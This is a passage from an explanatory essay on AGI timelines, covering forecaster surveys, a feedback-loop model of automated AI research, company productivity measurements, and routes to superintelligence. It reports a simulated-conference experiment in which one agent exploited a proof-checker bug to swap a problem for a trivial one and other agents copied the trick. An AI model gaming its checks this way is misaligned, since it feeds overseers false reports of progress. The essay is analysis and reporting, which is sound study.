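Newer researchers may exaggerate recent progress. They may also have seen only the fast part of it, since 67% of respondents to the 2016 survey thought their subfield was speeding up. If progress is accelerating, an estimate based on average past speed can be much too long. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, but its speed has doubled every five years. If the doubling continues, it will cover the other 95% in about 21 years, rather than the 380 it would take at its average past speed.

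Something like this seems to have happened with language. Cardie's 2013 answer implied human-level performance around 2093, but LLMs already handle most practical language tasks. Dollar's pessimism about grasping has held up better, since household robots still can't cope with unfamiliar kitchens. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but a system that does well in only some subfields could be dangerous long before then.

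Hanson still expects AGI to take a long time, and in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* he puts it at around 2150. He left graduate school to do AI research because impressive demonstrations in 1983 had convinced him that human-level AI was near, and he says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also argues that nobody knows how much research remains, and that if progress doesn't come in large jumps, this ignorance is a reason to doubt that AGI is only five years away. His warning about demonstrations is fair, but the current evidence goes well beyond them, since it includes agents that complete long tasks in real software.

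### What current forecasts disagree about

Most published forecasts give a date but not the number of steps it allows for. Sarma and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' large survey of AI researchers, the date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between surveys a year apart, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. A journal published these results in October 2025, but the answers date from 2023, before anyone had a capable coding agent.

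The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the June 2026 results. Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the values below are from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Erdil gave their dates in their November conversation.

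| Forecast | Endpoint | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (2023 answers) | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey (2023 answers) | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
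| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "First general AI system", which must also pass a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Full automation | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo (November 2026) | Superintelligence | 2027 |

The institute's dates make AGI seem nearer than its forecasts imply, because they apply only if most of its panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80%. The experts' median date on that condition is 2050, which implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even-odds date later than that.

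Different definitions explain some of the spread. The same researchers put full automation 69 years after machines that can do every task, though one might expect the two to arrive close together. But definitions don't explain why Erdil's date for full automation is 76 years earlier than theirs, or why Kokotajlo has the earliest date in the table for what is arguably the hardest endpoint.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same endpoint in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a more extreme case from an earlier survey by the institute. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when the institute asked for odds of one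 in some number and gave examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

Under the random-arrival formula, forecasters' dates alone don't show whether they disagree about how many breakthroughs are missing or how quickly they will arrive. Suppose one forecaster's median date is late 2032 and another's is 2050. Both could believe that two breakthroughs are missing, with the first expecting 0.28 a year and the second 0.07. They could also both expect 0.28 a year, with the first believing that two are missing and the second seven.

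Changes in forecasts over time are more informative. The Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five within a few years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Some of that fall may reflect a shorter list of unsolved steps, since LLMs solved much of what people used to mean by understanding language. But Hassabis cut his estimate from between five and ten years to two or three during 2026 while his list stayed almost the same, so he must have changed his mind about the speed of progress or the difficulty of the steps. Erdil and Kokotajlo also seem to disagree mainly about speed, though neither has published a count of steps that would confirm this.

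None of these groups has much of a record on AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, looked at five types of expert and found that all had moved their dates closer in recent years but none seemed especially reliable. The record on narrower predictions is somewhat more encouraging. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked earlier expert forecasts of milestones such as playing poker at championship level, and found that the experts had been too early on six and too late on six, usually by only a little. But those milestones were specific tasks with clear results, while most of the disagreement about AGI concerns loosely defined work without clear results.

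80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reviewed the year's new evidence in August and concluded that the main disputes continue because no clear evidence has settled them. Surveys could at least show where people disagree by asking three questions instead of one: which steps are missing, how often the field takes steps of that size, and how long each would take to turn into a working system.

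## Whether AI systems can take the remaining steps themselves

Calculations based on past breakthroughs assume that people will keep making the breakthroughs. If an AI system could do AI research as well as today's researchers, it could work on continual learning, sample efficiency and everything else on the lists. The only important step left for people would then be AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems.

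I. J. Good argued in 1965 that if a machine could design even better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote the passage and dispute the word "unquestionably". They argue that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the machines run short of something else that research needs.

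More than 20 researchers made a more careful version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI today. But developers can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, according to GovAI's summary of the paper. These AI researchers would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. Stan reports that some tentative extrapolations in the paper have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

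Hinton and his co-authors think the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But they also caution that these obstacles, along with hardware limits, could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. A workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who expect full automation and others who regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

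### How the loop works

AI systems help find better algorithms, which produce more capable AI systems that help with the next round. This loop doesn't require any program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as a research operation involving AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. It also warns that the research assistance AI already provides is not evidence of a reliable process that AI systems run largely by themselves.

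Progress speeds up only if each round adds enough to the next. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In simplified notation, their condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where *r* is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, *e* is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. An algorithm is better if it reaches the same ability with less computing power. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If ideas become harder to find, *r* falls.

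Suppose people improve the algorithms by 10%. If the product is 0.5, the loop adds another 5%, then 2.5%, and the total levels off at about 20%. If the product is 1.2, the loop adds 12%, then 14.4%, and each round is larger than the last. Progress can still speed up when the product is below 1, but only while companies keep adding people or computers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that technology in general can advance faster even as each improvement takes more work than the one before, because more people work in parallel and share what they find.

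The speed also depends on how long each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and treats it as pivotal. If developers need six months to train and test a successor, the loop can run only twice a year, however clever the researchers are. The same paper shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. That result doesn't rule out the explosion that Hinton and his co-authors describe, because years of progress could happen in months without such growth.

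### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the product, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year, and they set *c* at 6.5 based on how scores rise with computing power. The product then exceeds 1 only if *e* is above about 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index raises AI research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

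The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make 9% too high as well.

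At 9% a point, the product is about 0.56, so a 10% improvement in algorithms would eventually become about 23% and then level off. The loop would more than double the improvements people make, but it could not keep progress accelerating on its own.

The estimate could soon be out of date. It averages over more than a year in which models became much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues think *e* has been rising. They had almost no direct evidence for *e*, and their comparison stops at Opus 4.8, before GPT-6 Astra. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to do that unless it thought the models were helping. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

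Computing power could also hold the loop back. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power on the final training of models, and most of the rest on experiments. A million automated researchers would have to share computers for their experiments, and would also need computers to run on. Better algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers. In an extreme version of this, Cunningham and colleagues model capability as min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is the computing power used in training. Once *A* has caught up with *T*, better algorithms don't increase capability until somebody builds more computers.

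The loop might also speed up progress briefly and then stall, if AI can improve only some kinds of algorithm. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by 49.5%, so efficiency doesn't quite double. After that, progress depends on the process that AI can't improve.

### What companies and outsiders have measured

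Much of the evidence about automation comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities, and by OpenAI's own figures, its agents often fail at much shorter tasks.

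*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects instead of separate tasks. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects make a very small sample, and researchers may judge harshly when a machine approaches their question differently. But the test comes closer than most to what an automated researcher would have to do.

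| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research work that Claude leads | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Well-defined research tasks that take days | OpenAI | Its systems now do them routinely |
| Decisions about what to do next in AI research | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models |
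| Productivity with AI | Anthropic's staff, by their own estimate | About 4 times as high |
| Productivity with AI | Technical workers, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
| Overall pace of progress | Anthropic | No sustained twofold acceleration |
| Two complete research projects | Kirgis and colleagues | Engineering done, both papers rejected |

A fast-rising index is compatible with no sustained doubling of progress. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. The calculation is crude because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. Sarma and colleagues use the same level as a warning sign, writing that forecasters who expect AGI late will have to revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates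 more than half of AI research.

The index is still rising quickly. The remaining work may not get much harder to automate, or it may get much harder if the first 26% was the easy part.

### Running experiments and having new ideas

The main objection to the argument is that most of the automated work is routine. Agents write code, run experiments and tune methods that people already understand. If AI needs a new paradigm, an agent that runs a thousand experiments on the old one may never find it. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI agents might make algorithms steadily more efficient, yet be less effective at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. Sutskever and Byrnes think these breakthroughs are missing.

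*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), describes a deeper version of the objection, which it calls the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from text, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. A model can recombine those concepts very well without being able to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on just as much text, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

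This test is harder than the one Hassabis proposed, which has a cut-off in 1911, and it may be too hard to be useful. No single person before Newton could have got to general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries, and they had telescopes and laboratories as well as books. A fairer test would use a large group of AI systems that could run experiments and build on one another's results for a long time, and nobody knows how they would do.

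Hinton's expectations show that the objection and the warning are compatible. He told Fortune (2026) that the gap between the best AI and Einstein would close within the next 20 years, though perhaps not in the next few. He also signed the September paper, which warns that automation might soon trigger an explosion. Both views can be true if AI research needs far less originality than general relativity did.

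There is some reason to think AI systems could take some of the remaining steps themselves. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Scott Alexander expects that companies can find a new paradigm by trying the proposals they already have. If so, machines that can build and test a hundred proposals at once would do much of the searching, even if people had thought of every proposal. A narrow system optimized only for a higher test score might also happen to find something more general. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its weights during use.

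However, a promising design can look worse than an LLM at small scale, and an agent scored on quick experiments would discard it. Someone would have to decide that the idea deserved an expensive trial anyway. METR found that models designed no useful new tests for AI systems, which suggests that they are not yet good at such decisions, though they have done better at choosing the next step in a project.

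### What the mathematical results show

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI can have new ideas. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. OpenAI claims a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It has also published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Another project used AI to propose a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. In *Import AI 480*, Clark says he thinks it is quickly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge, though he co-founded Anthropic and has an interest in people believing this.

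Proving an open conjecture often requires a method or construction that nobody had thought of. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs and an automatic test selects the best. The system found faster ways to multiply matrices. These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than routine work.

These results are weaker evidence that AI could conceive a new paradigm. People had already stated most of these problems precisely and decided they were worth solving. Proving a famous conjecture is different from inventing the concept of a group, and the published results are mostly of the first kind. We also can't tell from the total of 722 manuscripts how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI has warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, and Genewein and colleagues describe some other results, such as refutations of the Exponential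 Time Hypothesis, only as candidates.

There is also no automatic check for a new paradigm as there is for a Lean proof, and even in mathematics the check can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. An automated laboratory with a similar bug could report rapid progress without making any.

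### Routes and bottlenecks beyond human level

*From AGI to ASI* assumes that developers have already built an AGI, which is where most counts of unsolved steps end, and asks how they or the AGI might then reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four routes, which could all proceed at once. Developers could scale up the AGI, discover a new paradigm, organise many AGIs into effective groups, or let AGIs improve their successors.

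The first and third routes might not need another breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that if companies could run millions of human-level systems, each much faster than a person, the result would be superintelligence, even if no single copy was smarter than a human. Whether many copies of one model would work well together is an open question. Large human organisations benefit from having people who know different things, and identical copies may all make the same mistakes.

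They also list seven bottlenecks:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- The money, chips and energy needed for further scaling may grow too fast.
- Large pretrained neural networks may not be enough.
- Research may get harder as the field matures.
- The abstraction barrier may keep individual systems near human level.
- Nobody has a fast, reliable way to test general ability beyond the human level.
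- Companies or governments may slow AI down on purpose.

Automated researchers would help most if research became harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. Training that many more people takes years. A company that already had an automated researcher could run 18 times as many copies within hours by taking computers away from other work. If computing power and efficiency together keep growing about tenfold a year, in little more than a year it could run that many copies without taking those computers. But the extra copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish, especially experiments on physical things.

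AI systems would help less with the other bottlenecks. An AI can design a chip factory but can't make concrete set faster, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers might also slow down deliberately, as Stan notes OpenAI did when it paused training of its most capable models after the attack on Hugging Face. Genewein and colleagues think competition between companies and countries could override such pauses.

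### How the number of steps matters

If AI research is close to full automation and the feedback loop is strong, the number of remaining steps hardly matters. Suppose people make one breakthrough every five years on average. Four missing breakthroughs would take them 20 years, and one would take five. If automated researchers made breakthroughs ten times as often, four would take two years and one would take six months. The difference between one and four missing steps would then be only 18 months, so it would make more sense to ask how long it will take to automate the research.

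People may have to take some of the remaining steps themselves, because an automated researcher could need some of the missing abilities before it can supply the rest. If good research judgment requires continual learning, for example, people have to solve continual learning first, and machines can't shorten the wait by much. One such step could delay everything for a decade, while a dozen steps that automated researchers could take might add a year or two. The commentators who say "one or two" steps remain haven't said whether automated researchers could take them. Anthropic's index is little help here, because it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not whether the remaining work depends on a missing idea.

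If AI only ever automates the engineering, the number of new ideas needed matters nearly as much as before. Suppose a breakthrough takes ten years, five to find the right idea and five to build and test it. If agents do the building and testing ten times as fast, the breakthrough still takes five and a half years, and four such breakthroughs in a row take 22. People would get much more out of each idea, and existing kinds of AI would improve quickly, but a missing paradigm would still arrive at roughly the pace of human research.

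A weak loop leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. If computing power is the main limit, the number of large experiments each step needs matters most. An idea that researchers can test on a small model might arrive very soon, while one whose benefits appear only at full scale would have to wait for a free data centre. That delay may not apply to Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, which he expects to need little further research once somebody has found it.
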